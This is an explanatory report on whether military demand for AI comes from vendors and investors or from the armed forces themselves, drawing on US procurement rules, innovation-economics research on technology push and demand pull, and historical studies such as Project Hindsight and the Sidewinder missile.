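# Who drives military demand for AI: suppliers or the forces that use it

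## How armed forces buy AI and who takes part

Armed forces in many countries are buying artificial intelligence (AI) software that finds objects in images, proposes targets, steers drones or drafts text. People who follow these purchases disagree about what prompts them. Some say that soldiers and commanders run into problems in operations and look for something that solves them. Others say that technology companies and their investors build a product first and then persuade the military that it wants it. Each account could be right about some purchases and wrong about others, so it is more useful to ask, for each piece of AI an armed force adopts, whether its users needed it or someone sold it to them.

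Who drives demand matters to anyone who writes rules for military AI, because a rule that misses the source of demand has little effect. Tighter legal limits on lobbying, or a company's refusal to sell targeting software, should reduce demand if sellers created it. But if a unit in combat wanted the software anyway, it will probably find another seller, and legislators would have done better to look at the military's own rules on testing and use. Most of the evidence is American because the United States publishes an unusual amount about what its forces buy and how they buy it.

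### What "military AI" covers

Image recognition, one of the four kinds of software that matter most for this question, picks out objects in photographs and video. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, applied it to drone footage that analysts had no time to watch.

Targeting and planning software combines information from many sources and helps a commander decide what to strike or where to move. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US data company Palantir. It merges separate data streams and intelligence for commanders and greatly speeds up targeting, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Other countries also buy it, including Poland, which signed a contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

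Drone guidance lets an uncrewed vehicle find its own way. *Military Innovation* (Lefeuvre, 2025), a study of four European defense startups, includes Milrem Robotics in Estonia, whose first product was software that detects obstacles and explores routes without a driver. Milrem later developed robot combat vehicles that fight alongside infantry.

The last kind is the general-purpose language model, the same technology that civilians use to write and summarize. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal mainly for office work that now offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it, and roughly half a million seem to use it nearly every day, according to a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026).

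A language model has millions of paying civilian customers before armed forces start using it. A firm that makes strike drones sells only to governments, so it has a much stronger reason to look for military problems to solve.

### The parties and what each one gains

An operator is the soldier, analyst or commander who uses a system in operations. Operators gain the most from a tool that works, since it saves them time and may keep them alive, and they suffer first when it fails. But an operational command rarely controls the budget lines that would fund a product year after year, though it can vouch for the product and pay for limited use of it. This description comes from *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay by Brian Katz for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Katz works at Vannevar, a venture-backed defense company, and such companies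 would profit from the reforms the essay recommends. The essay's account of who holds which money doesn't depend on those recommendations.

Requirements staffs turn reported problems into official statements of what a system must do. They can influence which products qualify through their wording, because a condition that one product meets may rule out another. Acquisition offices run the competitions, sign the contracts and manage the resulting programs. According to Katz, these offices have an incentive to carry out their existing programs, so they see a newcomer's product as a disruption.

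*From Silicon Valley to the Battlefield*, a 2025 Belfer Center paper by Steven Varshavsky, describes operators, requirements staffs and acquisition offices as working almost entirely separately. It draws on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, which found that feedback from troops in two training exercises, six years apart, never reached the requirements. Two exercises are weak evidence for so general a claim. The paper also gives a counterexample, US Special Operations Command, which has its own authority to buy special equipment and puts its operators in direct contact with developers. Such contact is hard to reproduce in a larger organization with more settled procedures.

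Political leaders, such as the secretary of defense and the secretary's deputies, usually serve for only a few years and want results they can point to within that time. Legislators vote the money. They gain a say over what the military becomes, along with contracts and jobs in the places they represent. They also have an interest in a budget process that many officials find too slow. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) records the officials' complaint and adds that the same process gives Congress the information it needs for oversight. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress.)

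A prime contractor is a company that holds a main contract with the government, and "the primes" usually means the few largest traditional defense firms. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the U.S. Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) counts five that develop the most critical weapons, down from 51 after the Cold War. The Belfer paper puts the primes' share of Pentagon contract money at 50 to 60 percent. They benefit most from large, steady orders, and they know how to work with a bureaucracy that baffles newcomers.

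Venture-backed firms depend on venture capital, money that investors put into young companies in return for shares, in the hope that a few will grow enormously. According to Lefeuvre, founders usually raise it in rounds: Series A pays for developing the product, Series B for bringing it to market, and Series C for growth after the first sales. The company is typically still losing money at Series B, and it wins over investors in each round by pointing to a milestone it has just reached. For a defense startup, a contract with an armed force is about the best milestone. The sums can be large. Helsing, a German maker of targeting software and strike drones, had raised €760 million by its Series C.

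Startups and prime contractors compete, but they also need each other. Startups borrow the primes' engineering knowledge, test sites and production tools, while the primes benefit from successful prototypes without carrying much of the risk of failed ones. Some primes also buy stakes in startups, as the Swedish arms maker Saab did when it took 5 percent of Helsing for €75 million.

Investors generally want to sell their shares at a profit sooner than the Pentagon's buying schedule allows. Varshavsky writes that venture and growth funds prefer to buy and resell within two to three years, and that they find government revenue hard to forecast. In its strategy, the Pentagon tries to address these concerns with longer contracts, purchase guarantees and loans. It also promises regular meetings to tell venture capital and private equity firms about operational problems. An investor may therefore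 hear of a military problem before any company in its portfolio has a product for it, which makes it harder to say who approached whom.

Large AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Google already have products that sell before they supply the military, and the Pentagon gives them many more users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* that adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil made them available to 3 million military and civilian workers. People who get used to one company's model at work may well ask for it by name later, though this is a guess.

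### One purchase, from the field to the budget

A hypothetical example shows the usual order of events in the United States. An Army brigade's analysts watch video from eight drones at once and keep missing rocket launchers that park for only a few minutes. The brigade reports this up the chain of command as a need, meaning an operational problem stated without naming a product or technology.

A requirements staff hears the same thing from other units and writes a requirement, the official statement of what a system must do. The requirement authorizes or guides a purchase. (The Pentagon began to overhaul this step in 2025.) It might call for software that flags a launcher within thirty seconds and runs on a laptop with no network connection. The document would look much the same if the brigade had written its report after seeing a company's software.

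An acquisition office now invites companies to compete, and Larkfield, an imaginary startup with sixty employees, wins a prototype agreement. This flexible contract, legally an "other transaction," lets the Pentagon try a product before buying it in quantity. The usual federal contracting rules do not apply, so the two sides negotiate their terms from scratch. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) lists four conditions and says such an agreement must meet at least one. Larkfield's agreement meets the easiest because the startup is a "nontraditional" contractor, a company that does not typically do business with the government. With this flexibility, however, officials may see less of Larkfield's costs. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, and in March 2025 the secretary of defense made other transactions the default way to buy software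 under the department's dedicated software procedure.

Larkfield gets $4 million and eighteen months. Its software mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, the engineers correct it with the brigade's footage, and by the end the analysts want to keep it. Because Larkfield won the prototype agreement in a competition, the acquisition office may award it production work without holding another, through either a second other transaction or a standard contract. Ten of the 18 weapons projects that GAO examined planned to switch to a standard contract at this point, and officials cited a clearer view of the contractor's costs as one reason. Larkfield sells one-year licenses to three brigades for $15 million.

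The software still has no place in the Army's long-term budget. To give it one, the Army must make it a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget. Pentagon leaders first set priorities. The Army then proposes projects and their costs in a document called the program objective memorandum, the Defense Department turns the proposals into a budget request, and Congress votes on it. GAO found that almost two years can pass between the proposal and the funding. New programs seldom receive new funds, so Army headquarters must also cut something else, which contractors and legislators will defend. A senior leader can intervene to make software a program of record. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to do this for the Maven Smart System by the end of the fiscal year, Harper reported.

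If nothing goes wrong, Larkfield's software appears as a budget line perhaps four years after the brigade's first report. That would be fast for a large weapon. GAO's latest average time to deliver a capability is over 12 years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

### The valley of death

Many products never get from a working prototype to production in quantity, a gap known as the "valley of death." Larkfield could get stuck there even with a product that everyone liked, because the prototype money runs out, the budget money is two years away and the company has sixty salaries to pay every month. A Pentagon program pays small or nontraditional companies to start production while they wait for money from the regular budget.

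The CNAS essay describes a second, later valley between production and long-term funding. Companies that haven't crossed it depend on yearly purchases in the tens of millions of dollars, which a command can drop when its priorities change. Those that cross it have programs of record worth $100 million or more over several years. Larkfield's license sale would bring in revenue but wouldn't get it across, since nothing would assure another sale the next year. Katz expects venture capital to pull back if too few companies cross.

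Estimates of how many products fail along the way vary widely. According to the Belfer Center, only about 5 percent of companies in the Pentagon's small-business research programs move from the second phase to the third, where they must find a buyer or other outside funding. By contrast, according to GAO's 2026 report, 42 of 50 projects in prototyping programs run by the Pentagon's research and engineering office moved to a program of record in fiscal year 2023, and 11 of 14 did in fiscal year 2024.

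These numbers describe different populations. The small-business programs are an entry point for young firms, and the Belfer paper attributes the low rate partly to the lack of a matching program of record. In the largest of the prototyping programs, the military services usually pay at least half the cost of each project, so a likely owner has money at stake from the start. A product's chances probably depend a great deal on whether someone with a budget wants it early, but the department's own figures cannot establish this. For prototype agreements as a whole, GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many prototypes led to production, because it does not systematically track the standard production contracts that follow from these agreements.

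## What "push" and "pull" mean and how to tell them apart

As the Larkfield example showed, the paperwork for a purchase may not reveal whether a seller prompted it. Economists who study innovation faced this difficulty long before armies bought AI. They asked whether new products come from advances in science and engineering, which they called technology push, or from what customers want, which they called demand pull. They never settled the question, but the mistakes they found in one another's work are a good guide to which evidence about a military purchase to trust.

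### The case for demand pull

Economists associate the push view with Joseph Schumpeter. On this view, a company's researchers notice a scientific advance, the company turns it into a product, and customers have little influence over what gets invented. Lasers and paper copiers fit this fairly well, since their developers had no clear market in mind.

Jacob Schmookler argued the opposite in the 1950s and 1960s. He assumed that inventive ability is widespread and goes where the profit is, so larger markets should attract more inventions. To test this, he compared the number of patents on production equipment with how much the industries using that equipment invested. Scherer (1982) reports in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* that differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the differences in patents. Scherer repeated the test with a broader sample from 443 large US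 corporations and again found a link, but investment accounted for only 54 percent of the differences. For patents on industrial materials, no measure of demand accounted for more than 20 percent.

Other researchers went to companies and asked what had prompted particular innovations. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) brings together the best-known of these studies. In 1969, Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis published a study of 567 successful innovations at 121 firms. A technical opportunity was the main starting point for 21 percent of them, market factors for 45 percent and manufacturing factors for 30 percent. In Britain, John Langrish and three colleagues examined 84 innovations that had won the Queen's Award and in 1972 attributed 65 percent to need and 35 percent to discovery. In 1974, James Utterback pooled 17 earlier studies covering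 more than 2,000 innovations and concluded that demand had driven 60 to 80 percent of them.

How strongly these numbers support pull depends on what the researchers counted as demand. Myers and Marquis concluded that about three-quarters of the innovations they studied responded to demand, but they could reach that total only by adding the manufacturing cases to the market ones. A factory manager who wants to waste less steel has a need, but no customer has asked for the change. Without the manufacturing cases, demand accounts for less than half of the innovations.

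### Mowery and Rosenberg's objection

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) made the best-known attack on this research in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They found the pull studies seriously flawed and in many cases invalid, mainly because the studies defined "demand" so broadly that it included almost any influence on a company.

Their argument begins with the observation that human wants are unlimited. People want to be safer, richer and better informed even before anyone has invented a way to achieve it. Any product that sells must satisfy some want, so a researcher who looks back at a successful product will always find a need behind it, even if the product came out of a laboratory and its inventors never thought about customers. Finding a need therefore doesn't show what led to the product. Commanders have always wanted to know where the enemy is, for example, so a researcher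 could find a "need" behind any surveillance software that an army has ever bought.

Studying only successes makes the problem worse, because it leaves out products that met a real need and still failed. Project SAPPHO, a British study, tried to correct for this by comparing 43 successful innovations with unsuccessful rivals, and found that the successful firms understood their users better. Chidamber and Kon regard this kind of finding as nearly circular, since a company that ignores its users will probably fail whatever its reason for starting a project. Attention to users may explain why a product survived, but the work on it could have begun for different reasons.

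Mowery and Rosenberg wanted a stricter standard, under which researchers may claim demand pull only after showing that the demand curve shifted. A demand curve shows how much buyers would purchase at each price. Suppose a company sells software that searches drone video, and 10 brigades would buy a license at $2 million, while 25 would at $1 million. The company's engineers halve the computing cost, so it cuts the price from $2 million to $1 million and sales rise to 25 licenses. The brigades don't want the software more than they did before. They have moved along the same demand curve because better engineering lowered the price.

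Now suppose that the price stays at $2 million, but an enemy starts to hide its launchers under trees and move them every few minutes. As a result, 25 brigades want the software at $2 million, and 40 would want it at $1 million. Buyers want more of it at every price, so the demand curve has shifted, which is demand pull in Mowery and Rosenberg's sense. In both cases, the 25 brigades would probably tell an interviewer afterwards that they wanted the software because they needed to find launchers.

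The standard has two weaknesses for military purchases. It is hard to apply, as Chidamber and Kon point out, because researchers rarely observe what buyers would have paid at other prices. This must be harder still when there is one government buyer and it negotiates each price in private. Mowery and Rosenberg themselves rejected some of the pull studies for relying on military procurement. (Project Hindsight, the Pentagon's study of the research behind its own weapons, was one of these.)

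The other, more important weakness is that a shift in the curve shows that demand changed, but not who changed it. If the video company's demonstration made 25 brigades willing to pay $2 million, the curve would shift just as far as it did when the enemy moved its launchers. It would also shift if the secretary of defense ordered every brigade to buy the software. Mowery and Rosenberg were trying to separate demand from technology. For military AI, one also has to separate demand that originates with users from demand that a seller creates among them.

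Their objection does explain why need and demand must be kept separate. A need isn't tied to a particular product, whereas demand is the willingness to acquire one, backed by money. The analysts who miss launchers have a need. They may come to want a certain program, but that becomes demand only when someone with a budget agrees to pay for it. A company can rarely create the launchers, but it can affect what the analysts want and what the budget office will pay for.

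### Why researchers reach different answers

Chidamber and Kon compared eight major studies and found that support for push or pull varied with the method and the level researchers studied. The studies that favored pull examined finished projects inside companies. Those that favored push followed one invention over decades, used figures for whole industries and countries, or criticized the pull studies' logic.

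They give several reasons why interviews about finished projects lean toward pull. Managers are unlikely to credit a laboratory for a success they could credit to their own reading of the market. They also remember a customer's recent complaint better than a scientific result from fifteen years earlier. And when money is short, executives tend to start by canceling projects without an obvious market, so fewer push projects survive long enough for anyone to study them.

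Long histories have the opposite bias. They nearly always point to push, because almost any product has some scientific discovery in its past. James Casey traced high-fructose corn syrup from 1932 to 1972 and attributed it to medical research on how cells process sugar. Food companies bought the syrup because it was a cheaper domestic substitute for sugar, so in a study that began with them, it would have looked like a clear case of demand pull.

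Langrish and his colleagues gave one another the same sets of facts about an innovation, asked what its origin was, and came up with different answers. This made them skeptical of attempts to name a unique origin for any innovation, although people still quote their 65 percent figure as evidence for pull. Four researchers with a shared method and the full facts could not agree, so a single "push" or "pull" label that someone gives a military contract after reading a press release and a budget document is worth very little.

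Recent statistical work has not settled the disagreement. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, followed 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Industries tended to sell more after the stock of inventions they could build on had grown, which supports push. Growth in sales did not lead to more patents, so there was no support for pull as a driver of innovation. Scherer and Schmookler had found pull, also using patents and industry data. But Scherer compared industries at about the same time, whereas Hötte looked for changes in one quantity that came before changes in another, which is better evidence of cause. Hötte's study is a limited guide to AI software, though, because it covers only manufacturing and because patents are a poor measure of how widely people use a technology.

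Most economists stopped arguing for one side. *Pushes and Pulls* (Godin and Lane, 2013) dates the demand-pull model to the 1960s. By the end of the 1980s, it reports, researchers had absorbed the model into others with many causes, and it then more or less disappeared as a separate theory. Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand was necessary for innovation but not sufficient. This is sensible as a general theory, but it does little to explain why an army bought one particular system.

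### Technology push, supplier push and demand from leaders

People who argue about military AI often use "push" for two different things. Technology push starts with a new technical possibility and doesn't require a seller. For example, a government laboratory might train a model to recognize vehicles because a new technique has made this feasible, then offer it to units for free. Supplier push starts with a seller or investor who proposes, finances or promotes a product before its users have looked for one. The product may use old technology, as when a company puts a five-year-old image recognizer in a new case and sends retired colonels to demonstrate it.

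Evidence for one kind of push is therefore not evidence for the other. Hötte measured push through patents and sales, so the study contains nothing about salesmen, campaign donations or venture capital, and it does not show that defense startups create their own demand. Likewise, proof of heavy lobbying would not show that the underlying technology came from industry.

Demand from leaders exists when political or senior military leaders order or fund a system that users had not requested. Writers on innovation usually count this as pull. *To Boost Energy Innovation, Pull Technologies Into the Market*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the term "demand-pull" to policies that use direct government spending, tax incentives and regulation. The National Research Council's *New Strategies for New Challenges* (1999) treats changes in US strategic defense policy during the 1950s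 and 1960s as a historical example of demand shaping technology. This makes sense from a company's point of view, because a Pentagon order is demand regardless of who thought of it. But an analyst who asks whether soldiers wanted a system needs to separate a minister's decision from a platoon's complaint.

Demand that governments create may also have different effects. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, reports that just as government policy built a wind power market worth billions of dollars, inventors filed far fewer of the patents that later inventors cited most. Wind turbines are very different from targeting software, so this is only a warning that a large budget from above will produce purchases but may not produce the inventions that users would have found most valuable.

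All three can occur in one purchase. A university develops a technique, a startup builds a product with it, the startup's investors get a meeting with a deputy secretary, and the deputy secretary orders the services to buy the product. Calling the whole sequence "push" or "pull" would leave out most of what happened, so it is better to ask who took each step.

### Five questions to ask about a purchase

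1. Who noticed the problem?
2. Who proposed AI as the answer?
3. Who wrote the specification?
4. Who paid before a contract existed?
5. Who keeps using the system when free to stop?

The best evidence of who noticed the problem is a record from before any seller appeared, such as an after-action report, a maintenance log or a complaint up the chain of command. The record should be specific. "Analysts missed fourteen launchers in March" describes a problem that a particular system may or may not solve, whereas "Commanders need better awareness" is one of the unlimited wants that Mowery and Rosenberg had in mind and would justify buying nearly anything.

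One way to tell push from pull is to ask who proposed AI as the answer. A brigade that fails to spot launchers could ask for more analysts, longer shifts, better cameras or software. Whoever narrowed these options to software turned the brigade's need into demand for AI. That may be a company or a lieutenant who writes code. Chidamber and Kon note that such "lead users," who both use a product and develop it, blur the line between push and pull. In this report, the lieutenant is a clear case of operator pull, because the person with the problem also looked for the solution.

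One way to tell push from pull is to look at who wrote the specification. A military office may describe what it wants and invite companies to build it, or it may invite companies to suggest something. The US Air Force did both at once in its small-business research program, and *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. In "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force asked for something narrow, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In "Open" competitions, which began in 2018, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

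Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Among 2,283 firms that had never won before, an Open award raised the chance of a later defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points and the chance of later venture capital by 12 points. A Conventional award had no positive effect on either, even though it was worth about $150,000 and an Open award only about $50,000. It did make a firm more likely to win further small-business research awards.

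So a product that a firm proposed can do better than one that officials specified, and "supplier push" shouldn't be read as an accusation. But the study does not compare companies with soldiers. Most of the Conventional topics came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, so the specifications that did poorly were largely a laboratory's. Howell and colleagues also count any later contract outside the program as adoption, even for a different technology, and a contract doesn't prove that anyone in the field used what the firm delivered. (Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success, but the cutoff method leaves little room for this to affect the results.)

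Whoever paid before a contract existed was willing to take a risk on the product. If investors funded two years of development before any soldier had seen it, the supplier moved first. If a battalion spent part of its own training budget on a prototype, the users gave up something they valued, which is far better evidence of operator pull than a letter of support that required no sacrifice. If a government laboratory paid, technology push is more likely.

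Investors may be responding to demand that already exists, so it matters when they invest. Howell and colleagues suggest that startups show their first small Open award to venture capitalists as evidence that a large defense customer is interested. Anduril, a venture-backed maker of military hardware and software founded in 2017, received its first US government contract through an Open award in 2019. Investment in such a firm after the award is weaker evidence of supplier push than investment before it, because the Air Force had already shown some interest.

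**Continued use is the best sign that a system meets a real need**, provided that users have an alternative and nobody punishes them for choosing it. GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users are evidence that many people at the Pentagon find chatbots useful, but not that they asked for the portal. Use can also spread for reasons that have little to do with quality. Utterback observed that a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more firms around it do, and a brigade may keep a program mainly because a neighboring brigade shares data in that program's format.

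The answers are evidence of different things, so they shouldn't be counted like votes. Who noticed the problem and who proposed AI are the best evidence of where demand began. The specification and the early funding show who shaped the product, and continued use shows whether the need was real, whoever first noticed it. Forces can come to depend on a system that a supplier first proposed, or stop using one that their own troops urgently requested.

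### Two counterfactuals

The five questions establish who did what, but a person can take part in a purchase without having caused it. It therefore helps to ask whether the purchase would have gone ahead without this vendor, and whether it would have gone ahead without this war or threat.

If three rivals had offered nearly the same product at the same time, the vendor that won did not create the demand, however hard it lobbied. Its lobbying may only have affected which company got the contract. But the industry as a whole could still have created the demand, because four companies promoting the same idea can have an effect that none of them could have had alone. An analyst should therefore ask whether the purchase would have happened without the winning vendor, and then whether it would have happened if no vendor had promoted products of that kind.

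If a purchase would have happened in peacetime, the current war did little to cause it, even if officials cite the war to justify it. The purchase may have come from an older problem, a leader's plan or a sales effort. A purchase can also depend on both the war and a vendor. For example, a war might create an urgent need that only one company can meet, so the purchase would not have happened without both. Both are then causes, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

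Counterfactuals are guesses, but some are better than others. Howell and colleagues could estimate theirs because the cutoff allowed them to compare hundreds of similar firms with and without an award. For a single contract, the closest comparisons are rival bids, similar units the vendor never visited, and allied armies that face the same threat but have different suppliers. If those units and armies bought something comparable at about the same time, the vendor probably mattered less.

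### Two test cases

A company might lend an infantry battalion a program for translating captured documents, free for ninety days, and the intelligence staff might come to rely on it. Deployed units can ask for equipment outside the normal, slower process by sending an urgent needs request. If the battalion commander sends one on day 85 that names the product, the demand counts on paper as operator pull.

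Suppose radar crews at an air defense battery get about forty false alarms a night from birds. They report the problem for three years, but nothing changes, so they stop reporting it and turn the alarm down. A software firm's engineer, there to repair something else, notices the volume setting and asks about it. The firm builds a filter with its own money and sells it to the battery's headquarters. Judged by the paperwork, this is supplier push, because no current request for a filter exists.

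| | Translation program after a free trial | Radar filter for an unreported problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the problem? | Unclear without records from before the trial | The crews, years before the engineer |
| Who proposed AI? | The company | The company |
| Who wrote the specification? | The battalion, but it describes the company's product | The company |
| Who paid before a contract? | The company | The company |
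| Who keeps using it when free to stop? | Unknown until the free period ends | The crews, if they leave the filter on |
| Without this vendor? | Depends on whether the battalion was already looking | Probably no purchase |
| Without this war or threat? | Probably no purchase, since there would be few captured documents | Possibly the same purchase, since birds fly in peacetime too |

The free trial could be an example of push or pull. If the battalion's files show a six-month backlog of untranslated documents and two earlier requests for translation software, the demand was pull. The staff were already looking for a product, and the trial decided only which company they chose. But if the files show that the battalion's interpreters were keeping up, the company created the demand, which makes it push. The commander's letter could be identical in both cases, and the company might have drafted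 it.

A request after a trial still has some value as evidence, because people can't easily ask for something they have never seen. Howell and colleagues begin their paper with a quote from Doug Beck, then director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, who criticized written requirements for this reason. He cited a saying attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for "faster horses." Ninety free days let the staff see what the program can do, but don't test whether they would give up anything for it. The battalion could test that by choosing between the license and, say, two more interpreters.

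In the radar case, the supplier clearly moved first, but the need existed before the product. A National Academies publication calls this latent demand, meaning demand that would appear if a suitable technology were available and people recognized it. It gives the example of Thomas Edison, who failed to sell an early invention and from then on looked for a market before pursuing an idea. A rule that kept company engineers away from military bases would have prevented the radar sale and left the crews still listening to birds.

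Any vendor can claim to have found latent demand by saying that soldiers didn't know what they were missing, and because wants are unlimited, this will always be true in some sense. The engineer's claim is stronger because anyone can check it. The battery's files contain three years of old complaints, and the crews had turned down the alarms' volume. If nobody had ever complained or worked around the alarms, the headquarters would have only the company's word that a problem existed.

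## What the history of earlier weapons shows

Sellers offered armies new technology long before AI. Wilbur and Orville Wright first offered their airplane to the US War Department in 1905, and Wilbur worried that people took him for a criminal or a charlatan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's the Best Combination?*. The Army had already put $50,000 into a flying machine by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, but the machine fell into the Potomac River on its first takeoff. Although the Wrights' offer of a finished product resembles supplier push, they can't have created the Army's interest in airplanes, because it had already paid for one.

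Older weapons make good test cases because enough time has passed to see which worked, but the evidence about them is uneven. Journalists, consultants and teachers at Defense Department schools wrote many of the case studies, as the Naval History and Heritage Command points out, so it matters who collected the evidence and what they hoped to prove.

### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s, Pentagon officials had to defend a large research budget. One objection was that the military could get much of the science it needed from work that NASA and the National Science Foundation already paid for. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, started Project Hindsight to find out where the ideas in its weapons had come from.

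*Project Hindsight* (1969), a report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo plane, a howitzer, two sea mines and a night-vision scope. Teams made up mostly of the Pentagon's own scientists and engineers looked for technology in each system that the previous one of its kind had lacked. They then traced that technology back to what the study called "events," each a new idea together with the work that first showed it was feasible. The teams documented 710 events and estimated that a longer search would have found two or three times as many.

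One event was the development in 1949 of a titanium alloy that engineers later used in the engines of the C-141 cargo plane. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole 2013), an official Pentagon history, reports that the C-141 cost 60 percent as much to operate per ton-mile as the older C-130. The C-141 team needed more than 80 events to explain the improvement, and no single one accounted for much of it. Sherwin and Isenson, the two officials who ran the study, report in their Science article *Project Hindsight* that better weapons typically came from many innovations working together, and that only 10 percent of these innovations had existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon.

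Military needs seemed to be behind most of the events. Researchers were trying to meet the requirements of a specific system in 61 percent of them and a more general technical need in another 27 percent. The remaining 12 percent came from commercial projects or basic research, or had no clear motive. More than 85 percent of the technological events occurred after the people who would apply the technology had defined the problem.

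These figures are weaker support for pull than they seem, because the "users" in Hindsight were mostly engineers who designed weapons. An engineer who needs a smaller gyroscope for a missile creates pull on a laboratory, but this doesn't show whether soldiers, generals or a contractor first wanted the missile. Even within the laboratory, need and solution usually came from different people. Engineers took or shared the technical initiative in at most 28 percent of cases, and researchers took it in the rest.

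The choice of weapons also favored demand pull. Where possible, Hindsight's organizers picked systems with a comparable predecessor, because their method compared the two. A requirement for a better torpedo is much easier to state than one for a kind of weapon nobody has built. The teams also traced only research that had ended up in a weapon, so they were bound to find a need behind most of it, as Mowery and Rosenberg objected.

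Hindsight's figures on funding are more useful, because they depend less on what people remembered about their motives. Between 1945 and 1963, the Pentagon spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent $6 billion to $7 billion in the same areas. About 95 percent of the knowledge in the weapons came from work that the Pentagon had supported directly or indirectly, although the others accounted for about 40 percent of the spending. Defense companies paid for about 9 percent of that work, using income from earlier contracts. Suppliers therefore took little of the early financial risk on these weapons, whereas today's defense startups often develop a product with investors' money.

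### TRACES

Hindsight's interim report classified only 9 percent of events as science and the rest as technology, which was unwelcome to funders of basic research. The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), from the Illinois Institute of Technology.

TRACES examined five innovations, most of them civilian: the birth control pill, the electron microscope, the videotape recorder, a laboratory technique called matrix isolation, and magnetic ferrites, which early computers used for memory. Hindsight started its count in 1945, but TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of ferrites begins with research on crystals in 1895, includes work in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

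About 70 percent of the events in TRACES came from basic research, meaning research with no practical mission, and this research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation. The timing explains much of the disagreement with Hindsight. Twenty years before a typical innovation, 70 percent of the basic research had already happened, compared with 38 percent of the research with a practical purpose. A study that looked back only twenty years would therefore have missed most of the basic research but included most of the practical research.

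TRACES had a bias in the other direction. It counted events only up to the moment of innovation, so it left out the engineering that came later, and its sponsor had as much of a stake in basic research as the Pentagon had in its own laboratories. Both studies also counted events, which is a crude measure. Hindsight counted the transistor as one event, for example. Members of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, complained in 1967 that Hindsight gave every event the same weight and that its teams could just as plausibly have split or combined many of them.

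Neither study is evidence for or against supplier push, since a company could have promoted the finished product whatever research lay behind it.

### The Army's 1974 review

In 1974, a team on the US Army's Materiel Acquisition Review Committee argued that trying to get useful weapons by stating needs more carefully had mostly failed. That approach would make sense if Hindsight was right that stated needs produce useful research. Acquisition Talk's blog post *Are better requirements the answer to acquisition?* reproduces long extracts from the team's report.

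The team called the requirements process, in which the user is supposed to specify what equipment must do before a developer builds it, "unworkable" for new types of equipment, because users can't describe what they want until they have tried something. It judged that the most successful new weapons had not come from this process, and that building and trying a good idea had "a much higher batting average," especially for the money spent. It therefore proposed that developers build cheap experimental versions and let users see whether they liked them. The Army would not set a firm requirement until full-scale development.

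The team listed equipment that "the establishment" had actively resisted: the Jeep, the Christie tank, the P-51 fighter, the Sidewinder missile and some Army rifles. The list is weak evidence because it leaves out the bad ideas that officials were right to resist. Two of the examples also fit poorly, because some officers wanted the product even if others did not. The Army asked manufacturers for a light reconnaissance car in 1940, which led to the Jeep, and North American Aviation designed the P-51 for the British, who were already at war and needed fighters.

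The team's narrower point, that nobody can specify a new kind of weapon in advance, has better support. Poole describes a 1963 study of the Air Force's six most recent fighters by RAND, a research organization that worked for the service. Four ended up with different engines than planned, three with different electronics and five with substantially modified airframes. Hindsight's teams found something similar with the Lance missile. Before work began, officials were assured that the necessary science and technology already existed, yet 41 percent of the events the teams traced for the missile occurred after development had started.

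Requirements can work well when the product is an improved version of something familiar. The C-141, which Poole calls a particularly successful purchase, came from a formal Air Force requirement for a cargo plane. This fits the team's distinction between new types of equipment and better versions of old ones. Hindsight mostly studied better versions, which may explain why stated needs looked so productive in its results.

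However, soldiers don't write the requirements, so a failure of the requirements process is not a failure of operator pull. The team wanted users to have more influence by trying equipment before anyone committed to buying it. It also wrote from what it called an "in-house" view and had great hopes for the Army's own laboratories, though it admitted that their staff had incentives not to "rock the boat."

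### Sidewinder, a weapon without a vendor

The Sidewinder is an air-to-air missile that steers toward the heat of its target's engine. The Navy developed it at the Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California, under the physicist William McLean, who opposed starting with requirements. *Three reasons military programs shouldn't start with requirements* (Lofgren, 2022) presents his arguments, drawing on Ron Westrum's history of the missile.

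The Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, is a good example of technology push without supplier push. Pilots needed a better way to hit enemy planes, and employees of a government laboratory, rather than a squadron, proposed the missile. Contractors worked on its parts, but no company had to persuade the Navy that it needed one.

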